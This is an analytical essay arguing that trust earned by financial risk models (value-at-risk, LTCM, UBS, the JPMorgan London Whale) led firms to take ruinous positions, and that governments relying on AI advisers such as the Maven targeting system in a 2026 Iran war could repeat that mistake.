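# Financial risk models, leverage and the case for caution about trusted AI delegates

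## Leverage, risk models and the argument from finance to AI

A financial risk model estimates how much a portfolio could lose and how likely the loss is. Banks and investment funds came to rely on such models during the 1990s, and in ordinary markets the estimates were reasonably accurate. In 1998 Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment pool for wealthy clients and institutions), nearly defaulted after losing far more than its models had treated as probable. Something similar happened in 2008 to banks and insurers that had relied on another kind of model to price pooled mortgage debt. In both cases, the firms had taken positions that were rated safe by a model but were large enough to ruin them.

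Governments now take advice from AI systems in wartime, and some of those systems have impressive records. A state that trusts one might repeat the financial firms' mistake. It might treat good performance in ordinary conditions as a reason to accept risks it would otherwise have refused, and then suffer a disaster in conditions where nobody had tested the system. How likely that is depends on how the mistake worked in finance, where it began with borrowed money.

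### Leverage, collateral and margin calls

Leverage is total assets divided by the owner's capital. Suppose a fund has $4 million of its own, borrows $96 million and buys $100 million of bonds. Its leverage is 25 to 1. If the bonds rise by 1%, the fund gains $1 million before interest on the loan, which is 25% of its capital. If they fall by 4%, it loses $4 million, which is all of its capital.

After a fall of only 2%, the fund holds $98 million of bonds against $2 million of capital, so its leverage rises to 49 to 1 without anyone deciding to raise it. To get back to 25 to 1, the fund has to sell $48 million of bonds, nearly half of what it owns, into a falling market.

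Hedge funds get much of their leverage through repurchase agreements. The fund gives a lender a bond in return for cash and promises to buy it back later at a slightly higher price. The bond serves as collateral, which the lender can sell if the fund fails to pay. A careful lender advances less than the bond is worth, which limits the fund's leverage. If the lender advances $96 for every $100 of bonds, the fund must supply the other $4 itself, so its leverage can't exceed 25 to 1.

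The lender revalues the collateral at market prices, often daily. When the value drops, the lender makes a margin call, a demand for more collateral, and a borrower who cannot meet it has to sell. A fund can therefore run out of cash and fail while holding bonds that would have paid in full at maturity. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which included the US Treasury and regulators, warned in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) that collateral can also give the lender a false sense of security. The borrower may become unable to post more collateral in exactly the conditions that make the lender ask for it, and the lender then has to sell the bonds as prices fall.

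The President's Working Group put LTCM's assets at more than $125 billion on $4.8 billion of capital, a ratio of a little over 25 to 1. That ratio is not alarming in itself, since the group also found that the five largest US investment banks averaged 27 to 1 at the end of 1998. The danger depends on how far the assets can fall. Patrick Parkinson, a Federal Reserve official, made this point to Congress in *Hedge funds, leverage, and the lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). He said that leverage is best defined as economic risk relative to capital, which is very difficult to measure. Firms use risk models to try to measure it.

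### What a risk model takes in and puts out

A typical risk model uses a list of the firm's positions and a history of market prices. From the history, it estimates how widely each price tends to swing and how correlated the positions are, meaning the degree to which losses on them occur together. It then produces a range of possible gains and losses, which firms usually reduce to one figure. The best known is value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If a bank's one-day VaR at 1% is $10 million, the bank should expect to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. VaR does not measure how far the losses on those days would exceed $10 million.

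A portfolio's risk of a large loss depends heavily on how correlated its positions are. Take a fund with five positions, each with a 1 in 20 chance of a bad loss this month. The chance of all five going bad together is 1 in 3.2 million if the losses are independent, but 1 in 20 if they always occur together, even though each position is equally risky in both cases. A model fitted to quiet years, in which the five moved separately, will give something near 1 in 3.2 million. In a panic, when investors sell everything risky at once, the true chance may be much nearer 1 in 20. According to the President's Working Group, something like this happened in 1998, when a shock hit many markets at the same time and portfolios that had looked diversified turned out not to be. The models also relied on an unstated assumption that a firm could sell quickly without moving the price against itself, and that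 failed too.

This is why tail risk, exposure to rare outcomes far worse than those seen in ordinary conditions, is so hard to detect from a model's output. An earthquake insurer has a lot of tail risk, but its accounts look excellent in most years.

Managers, not the model, decide how much risk to take, often by setting a risk limit, which is a ceiling on the measured risk that a trader, desk or firm may carry. The President's Working Group observed that how much estimated risk a firm can bear for each dollar of capital is a matter of judgement. But managers use the model's estimate to make that judgement. At LTCM, the partners used their own internal models to decide how much risk the fund could safely take, and neither investors nor lenders imposed an effective check.

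### AI delegates and their principals

An AI delegate is an AI system that advises, negotiates or acts for a person or government, called the principal. The term "principal" comes from economics, where a recurring problem is that an agent can do things the principal does not see. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) apply this idea to banks and regulators that use AI, and argue that an AI agent has more scope for hidden action than a human one.

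The Maven Smart System is an example of a government using AI in a crisis. US commanders used this software, made by Palantir, in the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can have it list targets and rank them by importance, and it proposes which unit should strike and with what weapon. Human officers are supposed to review every target before the order goes out. US Central Command also used the language model inside Maven for intelligence assessments and for simulating battle scenarios, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026).

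Maven had earned its users' confidence. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that in army exercises in 2023 and 2024 a cell of about 20 people using the software matched the output of a well-known targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. In the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, US forces used it to help strike over 1,000 targets. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, citing the Washington Post, describes commanders as having become so dependent on the system that the administration would have used government powers to keep it if the supplier of its language model had tried to withdraw. By June the Pentagon was already running a different company's model inside Maven, according to a sworn statement reported in Space War's *Elon Musk's AI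 tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, so part of Maven's record came from a model that was being replaced.

Nine months after the first strikes, the United States had not won. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who thinks that leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven's measurable success was in finding and striking targets, and that record was not evidence about whether striking more targets would win the war. In this respect, Maven looks much like a risk model whose figure is accurate for ordinary days. But the article is a magazine analysis based on interviews, and it does not establish that confidence in Maven made anyone in Washington more willing to start or prolong the war.

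### The argument in five steps

Put generally, the argument from finance to AI delegates runs as follows.

1. A model does well in ordinary conditions.
2. Its users come to trust it.
3. They spend the measured safety on larger exposure.
4. That exposure is to conditions in which the model is untested.
5. The loss comes, and it is larger because others did the same.

This argument is easy to confuse with the simpler claim that models are sometimes wrong. Suppose two funds use the same model to estimate that their bonds will not fall by more than 1% in a month, and the bonds then fall by 4%. A fund leveraged at 2 to 1 loses 8% of its capital, while a fund at 25 to 1 loses all of it, although the model's error is the same for both. The five steps add an explanation of why the second fund was at 25 to 1, which is that the model had been right for so long that its managers felt able to borrow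 more. If that explanation is correct, making a model more accurate in ordinary markets need not make its users safer, because they may respond by taking bigger positions.

The Iran war contains an example of the simpler kind. On the first day, a US missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people. According to Klare, the most likely cause was a human failure to update intelligence maps that still showed the site as part of a military base, and it is unclear whether AI contributed. Stale data can lead to a terrible mistake even when nobody has taken on extra risk because of a good record.

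The second step is trust, which tends to show when people stop scrutinizing. LTCM's lenders and investors accepted very little information about its positions. The President's Working Group attributed this partly to the fund's track record and the stature of its partners. Parkinson blamed "excessive confidence in LTCM's management" and competition for the fund's business. The lenders trusted the people running the fund at least as much as its models, so the episode is not a clean test of trust in a model.

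Stanislav Petrov is an example of the reverse. In September 1983 the Soviet officer saw a warning of five incoming American missiles and reported a malfunction. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes on military AI, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that Petrov doubted the alarm partly because the satellite system was new and he knew such technology often failed. Petrov also thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. If the system had given correct readings for twenty years, he would not have had the first of these reasons to doubt it.

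Danielsson and Uthemann again come closest in print to making this argument about AI. "Its very success creates trust," they write of AI in finance. Users come to trust it on simple, safe, repetitive tasks and then hand over harder ones, eventually including those that involve events so rare that the system has little to learn from. A typical rich country, for example, has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. They doubt that a rule limiting AI to advice would hold for long, because people who depend on the advice will in practice have to accept it.

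That covers steps 1, 2 and 4. They worry mainly about users who give the machine harder jobs. In step 3, the user keeps the same tool for the same purpose but relies on it to take a larger position. For a fund, this means more borrowing. For a state, it could mean a blunter threat, a smaller reserve or a confrontation that it enters because its adviser rates the odds as good. Step 3 is also the easiest part of the argument to refute. If users would have taken the same exposure without the model, or if they hold their exposure steady as their confidence grows, step 3 fails and only the simpler claim holds.

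The last step in the argument is that one firm's losses can spread to others. When several leveraged funds hold similar bonds, a fall in price triggers margin calls at all of them. The funds sell bonds to meet the calls, which pushes the price down further and triggers more margin calls. Economists call this endogenous risk because it comes from the responses of those who use the risk measure rather than from outside shocks. Price data from calm periods show little of it. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make it worse because a few large vendors would supply similar systems to many institutions, which would deepen booms and busts.

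### Flash crashes and flash wars

Existing comparisons between markets and military AI mostly concern speed. They usually refer to 6 May 2010, when US share indices plunged and recovered in less than half an hour, temporarily wiping out almost $1 trillion of market value. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) summarises the official finding that one very large order to sell futures on the S&P 500 share index started the fall, and that selling by high-frequency trading algorithms then drove it further.

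Scharre suggested in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) that autonomous weapons might produce a "flash war", much as trading programs can produce a flash crash. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the same danger as a spiral of attack and counter-attack too quick for humans to interrupt, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likens feedback between opposing AI systems in combat to feedback loops between trading programs. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that autonomous systems could shorten the time for decisions in a conventional war, but might also allow more time in ways that make nuclear escalation less likely.

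The fullest version is *Preventing a flash war*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. It calls high-frequency algorithms the "primary drivers" of the 2010 crash, which is a stronger claim than the official finding summarised above, though it also says the definitive cause remains elusive. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast, and the essay proposes a counterpart for war. Arms treaties would define a measure of escalation, and every side's AI systems would have to pause or scale back attacks once fighting passed a threshold. Treaties would be needed because no authority can halt a battle the way an exchange can halt trading. The essay acknowledges that an aggressor might still win its objectives while staying under the threshold.

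A circuit breaker is a sensible answer to machines that react to each other faster than people can follow, but it does much less to limit exposure. The 2010 crash was mostly reversed within half an hour, whereas LTCM had more than five weeks between Russia's default on 17 August 1998 and its own rescue on 23 September. Its partners spent that time looking for capital and trying to sell. They were in trouble because of the size of their positions, which they had built up deliberately and with time to think.

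The two dangers can occur together. *Preventing a flash war* describes a scenario in which an AI system warns that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land along the border between Poland and Lithuania, and commanders have minutes to choose among the responses it proposes. They defer to the system because they have no time to check it. According to the exposure argument, the deference would have begun years earlier, in peacetime, and the government might have stationed fewer troops near the Gap because its warning system had never been wrong.

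## How value-at-risk limits turned measured safety into larger positions

The third step of the argument, in which users respond to measured safety by taking on larger exposure, is hard to observe because people rarely record that a good run has made them bolder. Banks with value-at-risk (VaR) limits are an exception, because the limit is a written rule for how large a position they can hold at a given level of measured risk. A short formula is enough to work out how large a position the rule allows in a calm market and what the bank must do when the calm ends.

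### From a daily report to a capital rule

VaR spread through the industry from J.P. Morgan. Around the end of the 1980s, Dennis Weatherstone, the bank's new chairman, asked his staff for a daily report that measured and explained the risks of the whole firm. VaR suited the report because it puts shares, bonds, currencies and commodities on one scale, as a possible loss in dollars. A few years later the bank published its method for free under the name RiskMetrics, and its 1994 technical document helped make VaR the usual measure at investment banks.

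At the core of RiskMetrics is an estimate of volatility, the typical size of a daily price swing, written σ. The estimate changes every day according to this rule:

new σ² = 0.94 × old σ² + 0.06 × (latest daily return)²

Recent days carry the most weight in the estimate, so the weighted average age of the data is about 17 trading days. After a few quiet weeks the estimate is low, whatever happened the year before.

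Regulators then built VaR into the rules on bank capital. The Basel Committee, where national supervisors agree standards for international banks, amended its 1988 accord in 1996. From the end of 1997 commercial banks could use their own VaR models to work out how much capital they needed against trading losses. The economist Philippe Jorion, in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*, published in 2002, sets out the requirements. The bank estimates the loss that it should exceed only 1% of the time over ten trading days. It uses at least a year of price history and updates the data at least once a quarter. In practice it may calculate a one-day VaR and multiply by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The capital charge is then:

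charge = the larger of yesterday's VaR and k × the average VaR of the last 60 trading days

The national supervisor chooses k, which cannot be lower than 3.

The Basel Committee also introduced backtests. A bank compares its past VaR figures with the results that followed and counts the exceptions, the days when it lost more than its VaR. A correct model should produce two or three a year, and a bank with too many incurs a penalty. The count, like VaR itself, does not reflect the size of those losses.

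Jorion also notes that a bank could use its own model for the capital charge only if it used the resulting VaR figures in its management decisions. The same estimate therefore met the supervisor's requirement and limited how much traders could hold.

### How a calm market raises the ceiling

Suppose that daily returns follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero. A loss larger than 2.33σ then occurs on one day in a hundred. For a position worth W, the one-day VaR at 99% confidence is

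VaR = 2.33 × σ × W

If a manager sets a risk limit L, the largest position that the desk may hold is

W = L / (2.33 × σ)

Because σ is on the bottom of the fraction, the permitted position grows whenever measured volatility falls, even though nobody has raised L.

With a limit of $10 million and a daily σ of 1%, the desk may hold $429 million. If the market then calms down and σ falls to 0.5%, the same limit allows $858 million. The VaR in the daily report is $10 million in both cases, so a manager who reads only that figure will notice no change. If the price drops by 5% in a day, the desk loses $43 million, whereas it would have lost $21 million on the smaller position. Even without a loss, when σ returns to 1%, the VaR of the $858 million position rises to $20 million, twice the limit, and the desk has to sell half of what it owns.

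This is the permission effect, in which lower measured risk permits larger positions. The original Basel capital charge worked in the same direction. A steady one-day VaR of $10 million implies a ten-day VaR of about $32 million and, with k at 3, a charge of about $95 million. That is 22 cents per dollar of the $429 million position but only 11 cents per dollar of the $858 million one.

Low measured correlation also allows larger positions. If a desk splits its money equally between two assets, each with a σ of 1%, and their returns are uncorrelated, the portfolio's σ is about 0.71% and the $10 million limit allows $607 million. If the two assets start to move in perfect step, the limit allows only $429 million, and the desk has to sell $178 million although neither asset has become more volatile.

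A desk that doubles its position when prices become half as variable faces the same risk as before only if every possible loss shrinks in proportion to σ. The danger comes from large falls that do not shrink when markets are calm. A fall of 5% is ten times a σ of 0.5%. A move that large is effectively impossible under a normal distribution, but it does happen in real markets, if rarely. Jorion's data on shares and currencies from 1980 to 2001 include one day, the crash of 19 October 1987, when the price moved by more than twelve times the σ that the RiskMetrics method gave for it.

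The normal distribution also performed somewhat badly on less dramatic days. Jorion tested it on about 5,050 trading days, estimating σ each day from the previous 250. The model implied that losses would exceed the 99% VaR on 1% of days, but they did so on 1.52% of days for US shares, 1.66% for US bonds and 1.90% for the exchange rate between the dollar and the Deutschmark. The RiskMetrics weighting gave slightly higher rates, between 1.74% and 2.07%. At a rate of 1.9%, losses exceed VaR on four or five days a year instead of the two or three the model predicts, and a bank could easily attribute the difference to bad luck.

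The formula sets only a maximum position. A desk that was using half its limit before markets calmed has no particular reason to buy more afterwards, and a cautious manager could cut L as σ fell. The permission effect therefore depends on desks wanting to hold as much as they are allowed, and on managers leaving the limit alone or raising it. Whether banks behaved this way is an empirical question.

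### How forced sales spread

When one desk has to sell half its position, other desks with similar limits are probably selling too, because they see the same rise in σ. Their selling raises volatility further, which tightens every limit again. This is the endogenous risk described earlier, with VaR limits in place of margin calls. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, compare it to the wobble of London's Millennium Bridge. A gust of wind moved the bridge slightly, and pedestrians all shifted their stance at the same moment to keep their balance, which made the bridge swing further. The wobble continued after the wind had dropped.

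They also built a mathematical model of the process. It contains financial institutions whose VaR may not exceed their capital, and outside investors who buy more as prices fall. The institutions care only about expected profit and do not mind risk. Danielsson and colleagues chose this assumption so that any panic in the model would have to come from the VaR rule and not from frightened traders. When VaR must fit within capital, the largest permitted leverage is

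assets / capital = 1 / (VaR per dollar of assets)

In the model, the institutions' effect on prices depends on how much capital they have. With plenty of capital, they can buy when others sell, and volatility is lower than it would be without them. After losses, the rule forces them to sell as prices fall, and volatility rises well above the level that outside news alone would produce. Unrelated assets begin to fall together because the same institutions are selling them. In a simulation with identical outside news, the price rises much further and then crashes harder with the institutions than without them.

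In the calm half of this cycle, well-capitalised institutions absorb small shocks and so reduce measured volatility, which lowers VaR per dollar and lets them borrow and buy more. Part of the measured safety therefore comes from the same risk-taking it is used to justify. Danielsson (2022) goes further in *Perceived and actual risk*, arguing that the risk that models predict is negatively correlated with the underlying risk, because forecasts fall during a price bubble while the danger grows.

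A model of this kind shows that the mechanism is coherent, but not how large the effect is in real markets, and the size of the swings depends on parameters that Daníelsson and colleagues calibrated only roughly. Other models give more mixed results. Daníelsson and Zigrand (2003) found that risk-sensitive rules could either reduce or increase the danger to the financial system as a whole, and that when the rules reduced it, volatility rose and prices moved together more. *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle* presents a model of bank lending in which a VaR rule usually amplifies economic shocks but dampens them in some circumstances.

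### Jorion's rebuttal

Jorion wrote his paper to dispute the claim that VaR had caused this kind of spiral in 1998. Critics such as Avinash Persaud had argued that Russia's default raised volatility, that banks hit their VaR limits and sold, and that the sales raised volatility again. Jorion thought the capital charge moved far too slowly to cause such a spiral.

Yesterday's VaR determines the capital charge only if it exceeds three times the 60-day average, which requires a jump to about 3.1 times its recent level. For a bank with an unchanged position, using the fastest weighting of recent data that the Basel rules allowed, that would take a one-day price move of about 33 standard deviations. After smaller moves, the charge follows the average and rises gradually. Jorion calculated the charge for a fixed holding of US shares through 1998 by three permitted methods. It barely moved under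 two of them and rose more under the third, but that rise peaked only at the end of November, when the crisis was over.

Jorion also argued that banks held much more capital than the rules required, so a higher charge would not have forced them to sell, and that hedge funds and investment banks were not subject to the charge. He added that a spiral needs banks with similar positions, since otherwise one bank could sell to another with little effect on prices. Banks keep their positions secret, so Jorion relies on a study by Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien of daily trading revenue at six large US commercial banks between January 1998 and March 2000. The average correlation between the banks was only 0.12. Over longer periods it was about twice that, which Jorion still considered low.

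Jorion is convincing on the capital charge itself. The correlation figure is weaker evidence because it is an average over 27 months, while the critics' claim concerned a few weeks. Banks whose results were unrelated for most of that time could have lost money together in the late summer of 1998 and still have shown a low average. The six banks may also be the wrong sample if hedge funds and investment banks did much of the selling.

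Jorion also points out that people sell into falling markets even without VaR limits. Margin calls force them to, as do stop-loss rules, which require a trader to sell once a loss reaches a set size. The leveraged bond fund described earlier had to sell nearly half its holdings after a 2% fall to get back to its original ratio of assets to capital. But a VaR limit, unlike a fixed ratio, can let positions grow before the fall. After two quiet years, a fund with a VaR limit may have doubled its position, while a fund limited to 25 to 1 would still have the same limit.

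The slowness of the capital charge does not prevent that. Suppose volatility halves and stays low. If a method gives equal weight to the last 250 trading days, the rougher period drops out of the calculation after a year, and out of the 60-day average about three months later. From then on, the charge for each dollar of assets is half what it was. Averaging only delays the permission to grow, so Jorion's case against a spiral in 1998 does not refute the permission effect.

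### Faster limits inside banks and tougher terms from lenders

Danielsson and colleagues also address the question of speed. Banks allocate capital to their traders by formulas similar to VaR whatever the regulator does, so traders have to cut their positions when measured risk jumps. Lenders also tighten their terms in a downturn by raising the haircut, the gap between the value of collateral and the loan against it.

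The worked example illustrates how fast a desk limit could act. The desk holds $858 million, σ is 0.5%, and a one-day price fall of 5% cuts the position to $815 million. How the desk estimates volatility determines what it must do the next morning.

| Method of estimating σ | σ after the fall | Position that a $10m limit allows | Required sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskMetrics weighting (0.94) | 1.32% | $326m | $490m |
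| Fastest weighting under the original Basel rules (0.992) | 0.67% | $641m | $174m |
| Equal weight on the last 250 days | 0.59% | $726m | $89m |

With RiskMetrics, the desk has to sell 60% of its position after a single bad day. Jorion could fairly reply that commercial banks had to use the Basel parameters in their own management, which rules out the top row for them. Investment banks and hedge funds such as LTCM, which had its own VaR model, could weight their data as they liked. Even in the middle row, the desk has to sell about a fifth of its position, because a desk limit applies to each day's VaR and not to a 60-day average. Under the same method, the capital charge on an unchanged position would rise by less than 1% the next day.

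All the methods started from the same σ of 0.5%. *Model risk of risk models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2017) reports the same pattern in actual forecasting models, which give similar readings in calm periods and disagree much more during market distress. A bank that compares models in a calm period will therefore find that they agree, and may be more reassured than it should be.

Lenders can act just as quickly. A fund with $4 million of capital can hold $100 million of bonds when the haircut is 4%. If its lenders raise the haircut to 8%, it can hold only $50 million, so it has to sell the other half even if prices have not moved.

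So the reply to Jorion is plausible, but neither side tests it against records of desk limits or haircuts from 1998. The table also assumes that the desk was using its whole limit and that managers enforced the limit at once, though in practice they can grant temporary exemptions. Better data exist for the 2008 crisis.

### Leverage and measured risk at US investment banks

In *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, Adrian and Shin (2014) examined the VaR figures that eight large US banks and securities firms, including Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers and Citibank, disclosed to investors. They wanted to know whether the firms kept VaR equal to a constant share of capital. A firm that does so must halve its leverage when its VaR per dollar of assets doubles.

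In 2008 the firms behaved much as the rule predicts. VaR per dollar of assets rose during the crisis by more than five standard deviations, measured against its variation before 2007. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, the firms shrank fast enough that the ratio of VaR to capital hardly changed, and their average leverage fell by more than five standard deviations.

Adrian and Shin also looked at the five Wall Street investment banks separately, using 185 quarterly observations. If a firm follows the rule exactly, its leverage falls by 1% when its VaR per dollar of assets rises by 1%. The estimated falls were between 0.38% and 0.48%. When measured risk per dollar halved, leverage was typically 30% to 40% higher, whereas the strict rule implies that it should double. Part of even this weaker relationship is arithmetical, because total assets are the numerator of the leverage ratio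 and the denominator of the VaR ratio, so any change in assets pushes the two in opposite directions.

The firms also adjusted their size as the permission effect requires. Across US securities firms from 1990 to 2012, new debt funded almost every dollar of asset growth, and capital hardly changed. *Financial Intermediary Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (Adrian and Shin, 2008), an earlier version of the study, models the upward half of the cycle, in which leverage and balance sheets grow together when measured risks fall.

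The data show less about how firms expanded when measured risk fell than about how they sold when it rose. From 2001 to the beginning of 2007, VaR per dollar stayed within a narrow band, so the firms had no large fall in measured risk to respond to. The sharpest movement in the sample is the retreat of 2008, when measured risk rose and firms sold.

It is also unclear whether the firms' own risk limits or their creditors forced the retreat. In Adrian and Shin's theory, creditors cap a bank's leverage so that it has no incentive to buy riskier and poorer assets. The cap keeps the bank's chance of default constant, so the bank looks as if it were following a VaR rule of its own. The timing is consistent with pressure from creditors. Because VaR depends on past data, the firms' VaR per dollar did not peak until June 2009, about six months after the volatility implied by option prices. By then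 leverage had long since collapsed. Internal limits may have started the selling, but lenders who could follow the market daily had reason to act before the VaR figures caught up, and the effect on a firm forced to sell is much the same in either case.

### UBS and the positions that VaR hardly registered

The Swiss bank UBS provides better evidence of how positions grew before the crisis. It is an extreme case because the measured risk of its most damaging holding was close to zero. When σ is close to zero in the formula W = L / (2.33 × σ), the limit allows a position of almost any size.

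A desk in UBS's investment bank gathered mortgage bonds and similar debts into pools called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sold them in tranches. The top tranche, known as super senior, had an AAA rating and would be repaid before even the other AAA tranches if borrowers defaulted. It seemed so safe that it paid very little interest, so few outside investors wanted it and UBS kept it. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), these holdings reached $50 billion before the crisis began. UBS wrote them down by about $21.7 billion, or 43%. This was the bank's largest single source of loss and made up about half of the $42.8 billion it wrote down in total up to the middle of 2008.

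The desk had bought protection on many of the tranches, and reports to senior managers showed only the exposure left after hedging. Some of the protection covered just the first 2% to 4% of losses. On $10 billion of super-senior tranches, cover for the first 4% pays at most $400 million, yet the reports left out the whole $10 billion. For other tranches, UBS had bought cover from specialist bond insurers without allowing for an insurer becoming more likely to default as the CDOs it has insured lose value. The AAA rating was also an input to the risk measures. The bank regarded the positions as "VaR neutral", and they required little regulatory capital and disappeared from key risk reports.

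UBS could borrow cheaply because of its high credit rating, and it passed the low rate on to its trading desks. That rate left the desk a thin margin between its funding cost and the interest on the tranches, so it needed a very large holding to make an attractive profit. A limit on the face value of the holdings would have prevented a position that large, but most business lines had none. In March 2007 a group risk committee rejected a request for hard limits on the size of the balance sheet.

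UBS made the same assumption about its liquidity reserve, which a bank keeps to meet sudden demands for cash. The unit that managed the reserve had put surplus funds into AAA-rated securities backed by mortgages, car loans and student loans, expecting to be able to sell them within a month at an acceptable price. It couldn't do so when the crisis came, and UBS wrote off $1.99 billion of the reserve.

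The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly gambled with the bank for the sake of bonuses, and concluded that those who built the positions had relied on "the presumed robustness" of UBS's risk management. They even believed they were making the bank safer, because the desk did not hedge mortgage bonds waiting to go into a CDO but bought a hedge once it had created the CDO and kept the top, or super-senior, tranche. So they continued to add super-senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007, although some competitors had been cutting back since the previous autumn. A strategy paper from the end of May 2007 forecast further growth that would need much higher VaR limits.

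The bank's own account to its shareholders supports this. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a press summary of that account, records that the CDO and mortgage teams were asking for higher risk limits in 2007 while UBS's own analysts were warning about the subprime market. It also says the bank had based its VaR and stress tests on five years of "relatively positive growth". The analysts' warnings were less useful than they sound because, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the analysts did not expect AAA-rated securities to suffer losses either. UBS's risk staff had once considered harsher assumptions for their simulations but rejected them as unrealistic.

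Much as in the third step of the argument, people trusted a measure and took a larger position because of it. There were other influences, though. The board had set the investment bank ambitious targets for profit and market position, several other banks were keeping super-senior tranches in the same way, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission declined to attribute the losses to any single factor. UBS was also not reckless in general. It repeatedly refused requests for higher limits and for certain leveraged loans, because it had lost heavily on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s and preferred securities that it thought it could sell. The bank was under pressure to grow, and strict limits on visibly risky business may have steered it towards business that its limits did not capture.

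In 2008 UBS removed its US mortgage exposures from its daily VaR. *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* quotes the bank's explanation that VaR was neither an adequate measure of such illiquid positions "nor an appropriate risk control tool".

### JPMorgan's change of model in 2012

At UBS, the position looked safe without anyone tampering with the measure. JPMorgan Chase, the successor to the bank that created RiskMetrics, had a reputation for quality risk management, according to the Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses*. In 2012 its Chief Investment Office (CIO) held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default on their debts. One of the CIO's traders, Bruno Iksil, was nicknamed the London Whale for the size of his positions.

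*JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a case study, reports that these positions put the CIO over the VaR limit on four consecutive days in January. On 30 January the CIO switched to a new VaR model, and its VaR appeared to fall by half. By the formula above, halving a portfolio's measured risk doubles the size that a given limit allows, and here the allowed size doubled without any change in the market. The bank later discovered that it had not implemented the new model properly and went back to the old one.

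In early 2012 the traders were still building the positions that caused the losses, according to the bank's task force, whose findings the magazine CFO summarised. A risk committee had approved the new model. On 10 May the bank disclosed that it had lost about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator. The eventual loss was at least $6.2 billion.

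Accounts differ on how innocent the change was. IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings* reports that Michael Cavanagh, who led the bank's internal review, blamed "sloppy implementation" of a model that was meant to be more accurate. Investment Executive's *JPMorgan misled investors regulators report* quotes a US Senate subcommittee's findings, which accused the CIO of having "manipulated models" and disregarded several internal signs of growing risk. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a desk that is over its limit has an incentive to look for a model that gives a lower figure and little incentive to check that figure for mistakes. Jorion had acknowledged in 2002 that traders might "game" their VaR by arranging their positions to keep the figure within the limit while a small chance of a very large loss remained. He expected this more from individual desks than from whole institutions.

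JPMorgan's episode confirms that a lower VaR can make room for a larger position, but it is poor evidence that a good record makes people overconfident. The bank's Chief Investment Office had already exceeded its VaR limit when it switched to a model that gave a lower figure. Its traders and managers also ignored several other risk limits that quarter, which suggests that they might have kept building the position even if VaR had not fallen.

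## Long-Term Capital Management, 1994 to 1998

LTCM is a better test than JPMorgan of whether a good record leads careful people to take more risk. JPMorgan's traders were already over their limit when a new model brought their measured risk back under it. LTCM's measured risk was low, its results were consistent with those measurements for almost four years, and its partners knew that the model had faults.

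The fund began trading in February 1994 under John Meriwether, who had built the bond arbitrage desk at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. Many of the desk's leading traders joined him, along with Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who would share the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on pricing options, and David Mullins, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. *Arbitrage*, a chapter of the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's book *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), draws on interviews with several of the partners and their competitors.

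### How a convergence trade makes money

LTCM looked for pairs of similar assets with inconsistent prices. It bought the cheaper asset, sold the more expensive one short (selling borrowed securities and buying them back later) and waited for the prices to converge. A general rise or fall in interest rates affects both sides about equally, so the result depends mostly on the gap between the two prices.

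Many of LTCM's trades used interest-rate swaps, in which one party pays a fixed rate of interest on an agreed sum and the other pays a floating rate that follows the market. The parties never exchange the sum itself. The swap spread is the fixed rate on a new swap minus the yield on a government bond of similar maturity in the same currency. If the swap rate is 6.2% and the bond yields 6.0%, the spread is 20 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). LTCM thought a spread of about 30 basis points was normal for US dollars.

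A trader who considers a spread of 20 too narrow can proceed as follows. The rates are invented.

1. Buy government bonds yielding 6.0%, borrowing nearly all the money through repurchase agreements at a floating rate, currently 5.2%.
2. Enter a swap, paying 6.2% fixed and receiving a floating rate, currently 5.5%.
3. Collect the difference. The two fixed payments cost 0.2% a year on balance and the two floating payments bring in 0.3%, which leaves 0.1%.
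4. If the spread widens, close both positions at a profit. If it narrows, hold on. The loss exists only on paper and will have vanished by the time the bonds mature and the swap expires. Until then the trade earns its 0.1% a year, provided that the gap between the two floating rates lasts.

MacKenzie describes one such trade in which LTCM took a $5 billion position. The fund put up about $50 million for the haircut and set aside another $50–75 million as "risk capital" in case prices moved against it, so its leverage was between 40 and 50 to 1. Within eight months it had made $35 million, which was 0.7% of the position but 28–35% of the capital.

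If the bonds had ten years to run, each basis point on $5 billion was worth roughly $3.5 million. The trade would have earned its whole profit if the spread had widened by 10 basis points, and used up its risk capital if the spread had narrowed by between 14 and 21. It was safe for anyone who could meet every margin call until it matured.

### What the risk model predicted

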